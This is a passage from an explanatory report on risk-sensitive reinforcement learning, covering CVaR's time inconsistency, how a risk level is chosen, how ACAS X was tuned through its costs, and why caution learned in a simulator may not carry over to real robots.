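| Only after a good start | 18.72 | 0 |
| Only after a bad start | 18.08 | 0.8 |
| Always | 18.80 | 0.8 |

Gambling after a good start adds 0.72 to the mean and leaves the CVaR at zero, because even if the agent loses, it finishes on +10, which is better than any day with a bad start. Gambling after a bad start raises the CVaR, because the worst tenth of days are then exactly those with a bad start, and the gamble adds 0.8 to their average.

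An agent that recalculates CVaR after the day has started refuses in both cases, because it considers only the worst tenth of what can still happen, which is a loss of 10. By always refusing, it gets a lower mean and a lower whole-day CVaR than an agent that always gambles. This is an example of time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best by a measure at the start of the day looks wrong by the same measure later.

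Caution applied at each step also compounds. An agent that considers the worst tenth of outcomes at each of three successive steps is preparing for a run of bad luck with a probability of about one in 1,000. A designer who chose α = 0.1 might not have wanted an agent that cautious.

Deng and colleagues argue that the stepwise measure keeps an agent out of catastrophic states at every point, whereas a whole-episode measure may allow visits to them as long as the total return stays acceptable. If −10 represents an injury, a profitable morning shouldn't make the gamble acceptable, but that is mainly a reason to keep earnings from offsetting injuries in the reward. A separate limit on injuries would do this without making the agent refuse harmless gambles.

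At each step, many algorithms based on distributional RL pick the action with the best CVaR over the remaining return. This doesn't maximise CVaR for the whole episode, because it ignores what the agent has already earned. It doesn't maximise iterated CVaR either, because it applies the measure to the full distribution of future returns instead of nesting one CVaR inside another. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to a 2022 paper by Lim and Malik, and includes the walking policy for the ANYmal robot among the affected methods. That policy's α therefore doesn't correspond to a known fraction of bad walks.

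### A decomposition that overstates safety

For several years, researchers thought they had an efficient way to calculate whole-episode CVaR step by step. It relies on the dual form of the measure, in which an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest mean the adversary can achieve. For the two-route robot at p = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the adversary raises the crash probability twentyfold to 0.4, and the mean falls to −34, as before.

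In 2015, Chow and colleagues spread the adversary's choices over the steps of an episode. If the adversary doubles the probability of reaching a state, the risk level α also doubles there. An algorithm could then choose actions using only the current state and risk level. Many later methods used this idea until Hau and colleagues published a counterexample in 2023.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the error. In the counterexample, α is 0.5 and the first step leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1, the algorithm's policy takes one action if the risk level is at most 0.5 and another if it is higher. The true worst half of outcomes all pass through state 1, so the adversary should double that state's probability, which raises the risk level there to 1. In the algorithm's calculation, the agent would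 then switch to the other action, and the adversary would gain nothing. The real agent doesn't switch, because no adversary has changed its risk level, so the calculation overestimates how well the agent does in the worst half of outcomes.

Godbout and Durand prove that this kind of error can only make a policy look safer than it is, because the calculated value is never below the true CVaR. The value is exact for policies that ignore the risk level, but an algorithm that searches for the highest value may select a policy because its value is overstated.

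They also prove that no single policy of this kind can be best at every initial α, and they recommend training separate policies for particular levels of risk. In the same small example, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 require three different actions in the same state at the same risk level.

### Keeping a running total

Bäuerle and Ott published a sound method in 2011 that lets the policy see how much reward it has collected so far. The method uses the fact that CVaR equals the maximum over η of η − E[max(η − R, 0)]/α. For a fixed threshold η, maximising this expression means minimising the average shortfall below η, which is an ordinary RL problem if the running total is part of the state. The designer then searches for the best η.

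In the gambling example, a suitable threshold is 2. After a good start, the agent has 20 and can't fall below 2 even if it loses, so it has no reason to refuse the gamble. After a bad start, refusing guarantees a shortfall of 2, while gambling leaves a shortfall of 12 with probability 10%, or 1.2 on average. The agent therefore gambles, and the formula gives a CVaR of 2 − (0.1 × 1.2)/0.1 = 0.8, which agrees with the table. Moghimi and Ku point out in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* that a good start can also make such an agent more cautious. Once it is well above the threshold, only an extreme loss can bring it back into the tail, so it considers only extreme losses.

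In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives its reward only at the end of the episode, so it is hard to learn which actions helped. Muni and colleagues solve this problem by rewarding the agent at each step by the amount that step reduced its shortfall. In the example, a good start reduces the shortfall from 2 to 0, which gives a reward of +2 immediately. After a bad start, winning the gamble gives +2 and losing it gives −10. The total differs from the original reward only by a constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

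They prove that their learning algorithm converges if it keeps trying every action in every state. The running total can take any value, so they round it to a grid. Their bound on the resulting CVaR error is proportional to the grid spacing divided by α, so smaller risk levels need finer grids. One run covers every risk level because each α corresponds to a different starting threshold. This doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand, whose result concerns policies that are given a risk level instead of a running total.

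### The size of the problems solved so far

Researchers have demonstrated these methods mostly on small simulated tasks.

| Method | Most demanding test | Levels tested | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a gradual α (Greenberg and colleagues) | Car-following game; network with one middle layer of 32 neurons | 0.01 and 0.05 | Control over training conditions |
| Quantile gradients (Luo and Delage) | Lunar-landing game and pendulum | 0.1 and 0.2 | A reliable estimate of the quantiles |
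| Mean-and-variance bound (Tangri and Calliess) | Simulated four-legged "ant" | 0.02 (violation probability) | Costs in many episodes |
| Reward redistribution (Muni and colleagues) | Grid world with 5,000 possible running totals | 0.01 to 1 | A table of states and totals |

The smallest α in the table is 0.01. Nothing in this research suggests that an agent could learn from experience alone to avoid events as rare as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. The agent would need a simulator built to produce such events, or an engineer who specifies them in advance. An engineer who can specify an event can also write a constraint against it, which may be simpler than choosing a tiny α.

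The shortage of data is a good reason not to rely on CVaR for the rarest failures, but a weaker explanation for its absence from walking robots. These robots fall often enough to learn from it, and developers train them in simulators that supply plenty of episodes. At the α = 0.25 used for one laboratory robot, a quarter of all episodes are in the tail. The shortage is then manageable, and a developer's decision depends more on whether the extra caution is worth having.

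## Who decides how cautious the system should be?

A developer with enough data to train on CVaR must still choose a risk level, α. Most of the experiments described so far used values between 0.01 and 0.25, which leave enough bad episodes to learn from. But an α of 0.05 doesn't mean that the system fails 5% of the time, which could discourage developers from using CVaR, especially if they have to justify their choice of α to a regulator.

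### What a risk level permits

For the two-route robot, the effect of α depends on two other numbers. Let G be the gain from a successful trip on the short route, 10 − 6 = 4, and let L be the loss from a crash, 10 − (−100) = 110. A robot that maximises CVaR takes the short route whenever

p < αG/L.

With these rewards, the system chooses the safe route only when α is below 27.5p, which gives the earlier thresholds of 0.55 at p = 0.02 and 0.0000275 at p = 10⁻⁶. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the rewards relative to one another, but not on their overall scale, because multiplying every reward by the same number leaves G/L unchanged.

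| Rewards | Highest crash rate the robot accepts at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 550 trips |
| Crash returns −1,000 instead of −100 | 1 in 5,050 trips |
| Successful short trip returns +20 instead of +10 | 1 in 171 trips |

The length of an episode also affects which route the robot chooses. At p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the short route's CVaR for a single trip is −12, so the robot takes the long route. Suppose the designer instead treats a working day of 100 trips as one episode and requires the robot to use the same route all day. The worst 5% of days on the short route average about 3.4 crashes, which gives a CVaR of about 621, compared with 600 for the long route. The robot now takes the short route and crashes about once a day, because the rewards from successful trips offset the crashes in the day's total.

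The same α can also lead to more accidents in a safer place. If the short route's crash probability is 0.001 in a dry town and 0.02 in an icy one, a robot with α = 0.05 takes the short route in the dry town and crashes on one trip in 1,000. In the icy town it takes the long route and never crashes.

### Failure rates and bank capital

Safety regulators usually set a tolerable failure rate, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, and let developers choose how to achieve it. Bank regulators instead set both the risk measure and its level. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), an international standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which is CVaR at α = 0.025 in the convention used here. The standard also sets the time horizon, which starts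 at ten days and is longer for assets that take longer to sell, and requires banks to calibrate the result to a period of financial stress.

The Basel Committee set expected shortfall at 97.5% partly to stay close to the previous rule, which used VaR at 99%. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations respectively. When the committee consulted on the change in 2013, it explained that the new level would capture a broadly similar amount of risk.

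A fixed level works for banks partly because all their losses are in money and new data arrive every day. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed the 97.5% quantile on about six of them. If a trading desk's losses exceed it on more than 30 days in a year, the desk can no longer use its own model to set its capital. Aircraft makers could not check a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way.

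The calculation also has a different purpose. It determines how much capital a bank must hold to absorb trading losses, which is a remedy that doesn't exist for a fatal crash. Traders remain free to pursue the highest average profit within their limits. To prescribe α for a robot, a safety regulator would also have to prescribe the rewards, the episode length and the conditions for measuring returns.

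### Axioms for robot risk

Principles can settle part of the choice. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms that a robot's risk measure should satisfy, stated for costs, where lower is better.

| Axiom | What it requires | A measure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one policy never costs more than another, it isn't riskier | Mean plus variance |
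| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the risk by exactly that cost | Variance alone |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the risk | Entropic risk measure |
| Subadditivity | Pooled risks are no worse than their sum | VaR |
| Comonotone additivity | Pooling costs that always rise and fall together earns no discount | Mean plus standard deviation |
| Law invariance | Only the distribution of costs matters | An average that counts one named scenario double |

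Mean minus variance, a popular risk measure, violates monotonicity, which requires that an option that is never worse than another never scores lower. Suppose one route always returns +6, and another returns +6 half the time and +10 otherwise. The second route is never worse, but its mean is 8 and its variance is 4, so it scores 4. The first route scores 6, so a robot that maximises this measure prefers it.

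The measures that satisfy all six axioms are CVaRs and weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. This is a good argument for CVaR over VaR or variance. But CVaR satisfies the axioms whether α is 1, which gives the ordinary mean, or 0.001, so the axioms help a designer choose how to measure risk but not how much of it to accept.

Positive homogeneity is also open to dispute, since a chemical spill ten times as large may be more than ten times as bad. A designer can allow for that by penalising large spills disproportionately, but must again judge how large the penalties should be, because the axioms don't determine this.

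### Adjusting caution while the system runs

A fixed risk level can be too strict in a dense crowd, leaving the robot no permitted action, and too loose elsewhere. On the ANYmal robot, the operator can adjust the level. In *DiffCVaR*, the crowd-navigation method, Wang and colleagues have the learned policy adjust it instead. Ten times a second, the policy proposes a movement, a risk level for each of the three nearest obstacles and an extra safety margin around each. The three risk levels must add up to 0.5, so the policy can be more cautious about some obstacles than others but can't change the total.

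To see what this contributed, they fixed the risk levels, the margins or both, and ran 500 simulated trips with each version.

| Risk levels | Safety margins | Trips completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| Fixed | Adaptive | 92.0% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 85.4% | 14.0% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 84.8% | 14.4% |

Adapting the risk levels reduced collisions from 38 to 13 when the margins were also adaptive, but only from 72 to 70 when the margins were fixed, a difference that could easily be chance. The physical distance from obstacles apparently mattered more than the risk level. An older method that adjusts α by a hand-written rule, without a learned policy, had collisions on 48.0% of trips, slightly more than the 45.4% for its fixed-α counterpart.

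The learned version coped fairly well with conditions it hadn't trained in. When the number of obstacles rose from 20 to 30, it collided on 7.8% of trips, while an ordinary learned policy collided on 57.6%. All of these tests ran in the same simulator.

*DiffCVaR* also shows what it takes to turn α into a failure rate. Its filter requires the CVaR of a safety condition to be at least zero. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, this limits the probability of violating the condition to about 21% at α = 0.5 and 2% at α = 0.05. Without that assumption, the limits are only 50% and 5%. These are limits for a single step, and a trip has many steps. To keep the total risk of a trip with K steps below ε, the risk levels at each step must add up to no more than

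1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K).

For a seven-second trip with ten steps a second and a total risk of 1%, the limit on α is about 0.00014, far below the 0.5 that Wang and colleagues used. Doubling the trip length halves the limit. A developer can therefore derive α from a target failure rate, but only for a given trip length and an assumed distribution.

A risk level that changes during operation is harder to approve. A network that chooses α can still meet EASA's requirement that a model stay fixed in service, since its weights can stay the same while its output varies. But an assessor would have to show that the network chooses acceptable levels throughout the operational design domain. Training rewards the policy for reaching its goal, so the policy may learn to relax a limit wherever the simulator rarely penalizes doing so.

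One compromise would be to approve a ceiling on total risk and let the policy divide it. That would help only if the ceiling were strict enough to guarantee something useful. A short written schedule, with a lower α in rain or near a school, would be less flexible but easier to check, because an assessor could test each setting separately.

### How ACAS X balances collisions against alarms

In aviation, engineers have decided how cautious an automated system should be without choosing an α. Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules. In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted the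 system. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had detected that this crew was not following its advice and reversed its advice to the other crew.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a version of TCAS with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, much of it at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

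ACAS X gets its logic from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty. Each state describes the two aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they might collide and any advice already given. The model includes the probabilities of what the aircraft and pilots will do next. A computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. In each state, it adds the immediate penalty for each piece of advice to the average penalty of the states that could follow, and stores the advice with the lowest total in a table. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer for the 2012 version.

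The objective is therefore risk-neutral. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, places this kind of calculation in the reinforcement learning family, although ACAS X doesn't learn by trial and error. Its caution comes from the costs. In an early prototype, described by Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, the cost of an encounter was

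C + λA,

where C is 1 if the aircraft come dangerously close and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system issues an alert. If the system had only one chance to alert, it would do so when the alert reduced the probability of a near-collision by more than λ. At λ = 0.1, it would alert to reduce that probability from 15% to 2%, but not from 8% to zero. In practice it has a new chance every second, so it can often wait to see whether the danger passes.

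It is hard to say how many false alarms are as bad as a collision, so Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested in 2010 that designers choose λ by its results. Designers can calculate the best logic for many values of λ, simulate each one, and pick a value that meets the desired safety level. Kochenderfer and colleagues also proved that, if the calculation is exact, each resulting logic has the lowest collision rate in the model of any logic with the same alert rate.

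In a preliminary test with λ = 0.1, the prototype alerted in 13.1% of simulated encounters and TCAS in 51.1%. The aircraft came dangerously close in about 0.042% of encounters with the prototype, 0.017% with TCAS and 0.31% with no system. The prototype was thus less of a nuisance than TCAS but also less safe. A lower λ would have changed the balance between nuisance alerts and safety, as would more realistic models and a wider choice of advice.

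### Nine rounds of tuning

The later version that Holland and colleagues describe has many more penalties. The largest is for a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The system receives smaller penalties for starting an alert, strengthening it, reversing it or changing from one kind of advice to another. The penalty for advice grows the further it departs from what the aircraft is already doing. The system also receives a small reward for ending an alert.

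The team revised the logic nine times in fifteen months. After each revision, they simulated millions of encounters generated from nine months of American radar data, along with more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They then listed the behaviour they disliked and changed the costs responsible, sometimes adding a new one.

The first version reversed its advice almost five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the danger. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite, which turned part of the objective into a hard constraint. The first three versions also told pilots to climb or descend more often than TCAS did. The team made these instructions less frequent by increasing the general penalty for alerts and adding a penalty for departing from the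 aircraft's current vertical speed.

The main safety measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The final version had a simulated risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. It reversed its advice about two-thirds less often. It also issued far fewer alerts, although Holland and colleagues give the reduction as 59% in their abstract and summary table but 50% in the text. The rate at which it strengthened an existing alert rose by 6%, because the system now tried the mildest safe advice first.

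Experts from several organisations set these priorities. They required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Everyone in the field already understood that standard, and using it meant the experts didn't have to decide from scratch how much risk was acceptable. A developer of a new kind of robot may have no accepted predecessor to compare it with.

Tuning also depends on the model. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed this to the model, which didn't include such approaches. The developers later made a separate table for them. Stroeve warns that designers may tune ACAS X to the assumptions of their own simulations, and recommends approving it with sufficiently independent methods. In Stroeve's simulations, which included sensor errors and varied pilot responses,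 the pilots' behaviour affected performance much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X.

Good average results don't prove that every entry in the table is safe. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used a theorem prover to establish when each piece of advice prevents a near-collision, assuming that the other aircraft flies straight and the pilot responds within a few seconds. They compared the table with these conditions and found that parts of it were provably safe, but that in other situations following the advice could lead to a near-collision. Some of those situations may be harmless, because ACAS X can correct its advice later and the researchers didn't rely on it doing so. They passed the results to the developers, who could examine specific entries without arguing about the cost weights.

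### From the table to the cockpit

RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, published the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, in 2018 as DO-385 and ED-256. A standard for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, followed in 2020. The ACAS Xa standard defines 362 algorithms over 489 pages, according to Stroeve, but leaves out the decision model and reward function used to compute the tables. Manufacturers receive the finished tables from RTCA, so they can build the system without knowing what penalty its designers assigned to a false alarm.

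This was a change for the people who certify such systems, because engineers can't read a table of numbers the way they read a set of rules. The 2010 report predicted that simulation studies and flight tests would remain the core of certification, but that the safety community would also need confidence in the method that produced the table.

Memory is another obstacle, though mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Stroeve puts the ACAS Xa tables at 80 megabytes and the ACAS Xu tables at 5 gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space, but the networks make some mistakes, and a mistake could send an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

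The remedy is a correction table. After training, a program checks the network's answer at every point in the original table and records the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if there is no entry. A less accurate network needs a larger correction table, but the advice is still correct.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests this on simplified, open-source versions of the two systems. The networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of points in the horizontal version and 97.77% in the vertical one. With corrections, they took up 4.76 and 222.83 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte), whereas an uncompressed table-based system needs at least 4,096 MiB. The real tables cover many more situations, so their compressed versions would be considerably larger. The guarantee also applies only to the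 points in the table. For situations between those points, this method uses the nearest point, while the original system blends the values of several.

Compression of this kind is possible because the table defines a correct answer for every point. The designers decide how cautious the system should be before anyone trains a network, and an assessor can then check the network exhaustively against the table. A table calculated with a risk measure could be compressed and checked in the same way. An assessor has no such table for a policy learned directly from experience.

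### Are cost weights easier to defend than α?

In ACAS X, each cost is assigned to an event that pilots and engineers can recognise. If pilots complain about reversals, the team can raise the cost of reversals and see how the system's behaviour changes. α applies to everything that affects the return, so lowering it to prevent one kind of accident may change unrelated behaviour.

Expected cost also suits the way assessors judge the system. The risk ratio and the alert rate are both averages over many encounters, and minimising a weighted sum of such averages is a direct way to improve them. CVaR could do worse. If the designers of the 2010 prototype had used it, they might have minimised the average cost of the worst 5% of encounters. Once the system alerted in more than 5% of encounters, that worst group would consist entirely of near-collisions and alerts. Further false alarms would then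 not affect the score, even if the system alerted in every encounter.

Cost weights otherwise differ from α only in being more familiar. Their values came from repeated adjustment, and Holland and colleagues justify them by the behaviour they produced. Designers could choose α the same way: train a policy at each of several risk levels, measure how often each policy fails, and keep the best performer among those with an acceptable failure rate. The assessor would examine the measured failures in either case.

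A stronger reason to leave out α is that it often duplicates a choice the designer has already made. For the two-route robot, lowering α has the same effect as raising the crash penalty. A team already adjusting its crash penalty would have two settings for the same thing and couldn't tell from the robot's behaviour which one was wrong. CVaR is more useful when bad outcomes vary widely and the designer can't list them all in advance, provided the reward reflects how bad they are.

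## Does caution learned in a simulator hold in the real world?

A risk measure can only account for outcomes that occur in training, and most policies for physical machines train in a simulator. A policy that is cautious in simulation may still fail in the real world in ways that the simulator rarely or never produced.

### Why the gap matters most in the tail

Robots can learn directly from the real world, but slowly. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan et al., 2020) reports that simple skills such as opening a door or stacking toy bricks took two to four hours of practice. That is tolerable for an arm on a bench, but a car or a walking robot would crash repeatedly while it learned. In a simulator, crashes do no damage and training is faster. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* describes training 2,048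 simulated robots in parallel for 15 minutes, which amounts to about 340 hours of walking at the real robot's rate of 50 commands a second.

But simulators are wrong in places. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) lists motors, contacts between surfaces and delays among the things they usually get wrong. Engineers can correct a simulator most easily for ordinary operation, because they have plenty of real data on it. They have little data on rare failures, which often come from something the simulator omits.

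Suppose that in the real world, the two-route robot crashes on two in every 1,000 short trips, once because of ice and once for other reasons, and that the simulator has no ice.

| Short route | Simulator | Real world |
|---|---|---|
| Crash probability | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Mean return | 9.89 | 9.78 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 7.8 | 5.6 |

The error in CVaR is 20 times the error in the mean, because CVaR divides the crash probability by α. The long route returns 6, so a robot that maximises CVaR should take it, but the error makes a robot trained without ice take the short one. A risk-neutral robot takes the short route whether or not its training included ice.

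### Randomness and ignorance

The robot's designer faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness inside the model. For example, the simulated robot crashes on one trip in 1,000, and nobody can predict which. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about how well the model matches reality, such as whether the real crash rate is one in 1,000 or one in 50. Running the simulator for longer gives a better estimate of the simulated rate, but no information about the real one.

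A standard distributional critic measures only randomness, because it learns the spread of returns that the simulator produces. Schneider and colleagues call this spread the "intrinsic uncertainty" of a robot's interaction with its environment. If every simulated floor has the same friction, the critic's distribution includes no uncertainty about friction, even if the designer knows little about real floors.

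### What CVaR guarantees about the real world

CVaR nevertheless gives some protection against ignorance, and this is the best argument for combining it with a simulator. It uses the adversary from the dual form of CVaR, who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. Let this adversary stand for the real world. Write P for probabilities in the simulator and Q for probabilities in reality, and assume that

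Q(outcome) ≤ P(outcome)/α for every outcome.

To find the world with the lowest average return, start with the worst outcome and multiply its probability by 1/α, then do the same for the next worst, and stop when the probabilities add up to 1. By then, exactly the worst fraction α of simulated outcomes has been used. The average return in this world is therefore the average over that fraction, which is CVaR. In any other world that satisfies the assumption, the policy does at least as well on average:

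mean return in reality ≥ CVaR_α(R) in the simulator.

With a simulated crash probability of 0.001 and α = 0.05, the worst such world has a crash probability of 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. The short route's mean return there is 10 − 110 × 0.02 = 7.8, which equals its CVaR in the simulator. So if the true crash probability is at most 0.02, the robot's average return will be at least 7.8. This protects only the average return. The robot still takes the short route, and in the worst world it would crash on one trip in 50.

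Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, state this result for tasks with many steps. The adversary may change the probabilities at every step, provided that the factors along any path multiply to no more than 1/α. (The later counterexample to their method of finding policies doesn't affect this equivalence, which concerns a policy that is already fixed.)

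Small simulator errors can exceed this budget over a long task. Suppose a walking robot slips on 1% of its steps in the simulator and 2% in reality. Over 1,000 steps, a typical real walk has 20 slips. Such a walk is 2²⁰ × (0.98/0.99)⁹⁸⁰, or about 50, times as likely in reality as in the simulator. The limit at α = 0.05 is 20, so doubling one small probability is enough to break the assumption. Many simulator errors persist in this way. For example, a motor that is weaker than its model is weaker at every step. Iterated CVaR renews the adversary's budget at each step, so it covers persistent errors, but Chow and colleagues consider it very conservative.

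The equivalence also shows how little CVaR can do at a high α. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* adds a rare danger to the reward by hand. At each step on which the robot rolled by more than one radian, the simulator subtracted 100 points with a probability of one in 10,000. This was expected to have little effect on the average return and a large effect on the worst outcomes. But the policy was trained at α = 0.5, where CVaR can at most double the weight of any event, so a penalty that averaged 0.01 points per step counted as 0.02 at most. The policy's robustness probably came mainly from other kinds of randomness in training, such as pushes and rough ground.

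The entropic risk measure has a similar interpretation. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, give it, for negative β, as

EntRM_β(R) = the minimum over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q, P)/|β| },

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. The adversary has no fixed limit but pays more the further it departs from the simulator. For the short route at p = 0.02 and β = −0.02, it raises the crash probability to about 16%. Noorani and colleagues trained policies to balance a simulated pole of length 0.5, then tested them on poles between 0.2 and 0.8. The risk-neutral policy became much worse when the length changed, and the risk-sensitive methods were more robust.

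### Failures the simulator never produces

If the simulated robot never crashes, no risk level makes it more cautious about crashes, because a crash probability of zero divided by α is still zero. The entropic measure has the same limitation, since the divergence is infinite for any world that contains an outcome with zero probability in the simulator. If all real crashes happen on ice and the simulator has no ice, the two-route robot takes the short route at every α and every β.

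More simulated experience doesn't solve this problem either. In *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024) trained agents to divert air taxis over New York City when a flight became dangerous because of hazards such as low batteries, wind, no-fly zones and areas where an aircraft might lose control. Training took more than 798 million flights and 266 million simulated flight hours, or about 30,000 years. The agents learned from ordinary rewards and penalties, without a risk measure.

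In tests where most planned routes crossed a danger area, 95.2% of aircraft reached a landing site with the better agent, compared with 76.1% under hand-written rules and 46.2% with no intervention. With the agent, 0.07% of aircraft lost control, compared with 21.8% under the rules.

By the 3/n rule, even 266 million hours without a failure would have supported an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner, and it would apply only to the simulator. The tests used one danger area that never moved, and Alvarez and colleagues leave moving and multiple hazards to future work. They also found that some of the agents' routes might be unsuitable for real operations, and they call for rigorous verification and validation of both the simulator and the agents.

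### Training in many simulators at once

Designers can reduce their dependence on one simulator through domain randomisation, in which the simulator redraws friction, mass and other uncertain quantities from a chosen range, often for each episode. The policy then can't rely on any single value, and the spread of returns learned by a distributional critic includes the uncertainty about friction.

He and Xu describe several early successes. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues varied the textures, lighting and camera positions in simulated scenes, and a detector trained only on these synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delay, and a real robot pushed objects without further training. OpenAI automatically widened the range of these variations as its policy improved, and a robot hand learned to manipulate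 a Rubik's Cube.

According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known theoretical bounds on the gap between simulation and reality that remains after randomisation assume a finite set of actions. They therefore don't cover most motors, which accept a continuous range of commands. Ordinary randomisation also maximises average performance across simulators, and *SPiDR* (2025) warns that averaging can underestimate the true harm. A policy that does 1 unit of damage in half of the simulators and 5 in the other half meets a limit of 3 on average, but breaks it if the real world resembles the second half.

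One remedy is to apply CVaR across the simulators. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) did this in *EPOpt* for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. For each update, they drew 240 versions of the robot with different body masses, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and ran each version once. They used every episode for the first half of training, because using only the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable, and then used only the worst fraction α. They then tested the policies on a grid of different simulated robots.

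| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Randomised, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Randomised, α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Randomised, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean and tripled the 10th percentile. Adding CVaR at α = 0.1 then doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5%. Reducing α to 0.05 lowered the mean further and barely improved the 5th percentile.

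Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the body mass fixed and only the other three quantities varied. It still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as well as a policy trained on different masses. Caution about one hazard can therefore carry over to another that calls for similar behaviour. A robot that learns to take short steps because of pushes may also stay upright on ice it has never encountered. The equivalence with CVaR doesn't guarantee this, and a designer can't know in advance which hazards the caution will cover.

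CVaR over a set of simulators can be calculated from the returns of individual trips or from each simulator's mean return. Suppose the two-route robot's designer thinks there is a 90% chance that the crash rate is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.02. Over all simulated trips, the crash rate averages 0.0029, and the short route's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 3.62, so the robot takes the long route. The designer could instead calculate the short route's mean return in each simulator and then average the worst 5% of simulators. These all have a crash rate of 0.02 and a mean return of 7.8, so the robot takes the short route. The first calculation penalizes both bad luck and uncertainty about the crash rate, while the second penalizes only the uncertainty. *EPOpt* states the second as its objective, but its algorithm runs each simulated robot once and ranks the episodes, so it can't distinguish a difficult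 robot from an unlucky run.

Robust RL goes further and trains against the worst conditions in some permitted set. Pinto and colleagues, for example, trained an adversary to apply forces that destabilised the robot. According to He and Xu, both this method and *EPOpt* are forms of domain randomisation that optimise the lower tail of returns instead of the mean. They judge that such caution helps when the target environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

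### How legged robots crossed the gap

Companies have put legged robots into service with policies trained largely in simulation. Developers combined randomisation with better models of the motors. In 2018, Jie Tan and colleagues found that randomisation was not enough for a four-legged robot until they had improved the model of its motors. The following year, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations with a network trained on real measurements, and policies for ANYmal then worked on the real robot without further training.

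Developers also had to prepare robots for unfamiliar ground outside the laboratory. Tang and colleagues describe two common techniques. One makes the simulated terrain gradually harder. The other trains a policy that has perfect information about the terrain and then trains a second policy to imitate it using only the robot's own sensors.

None of these techniques requires a risk measure, so the sim-to-real gap doesn't explain why developers left risk measures out. The gap is, if anything, a reason to use them, but developers had found another way to handle it.

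Because legged robots survive most falls, engineers can watch a real one fail, work out what the simulator omitted and add it. An airliner's rarest failures may never occur during testing, so success with these robots is weak evidence that randomised training would be enough for an airliner.

### Risk-averse policies on real robots

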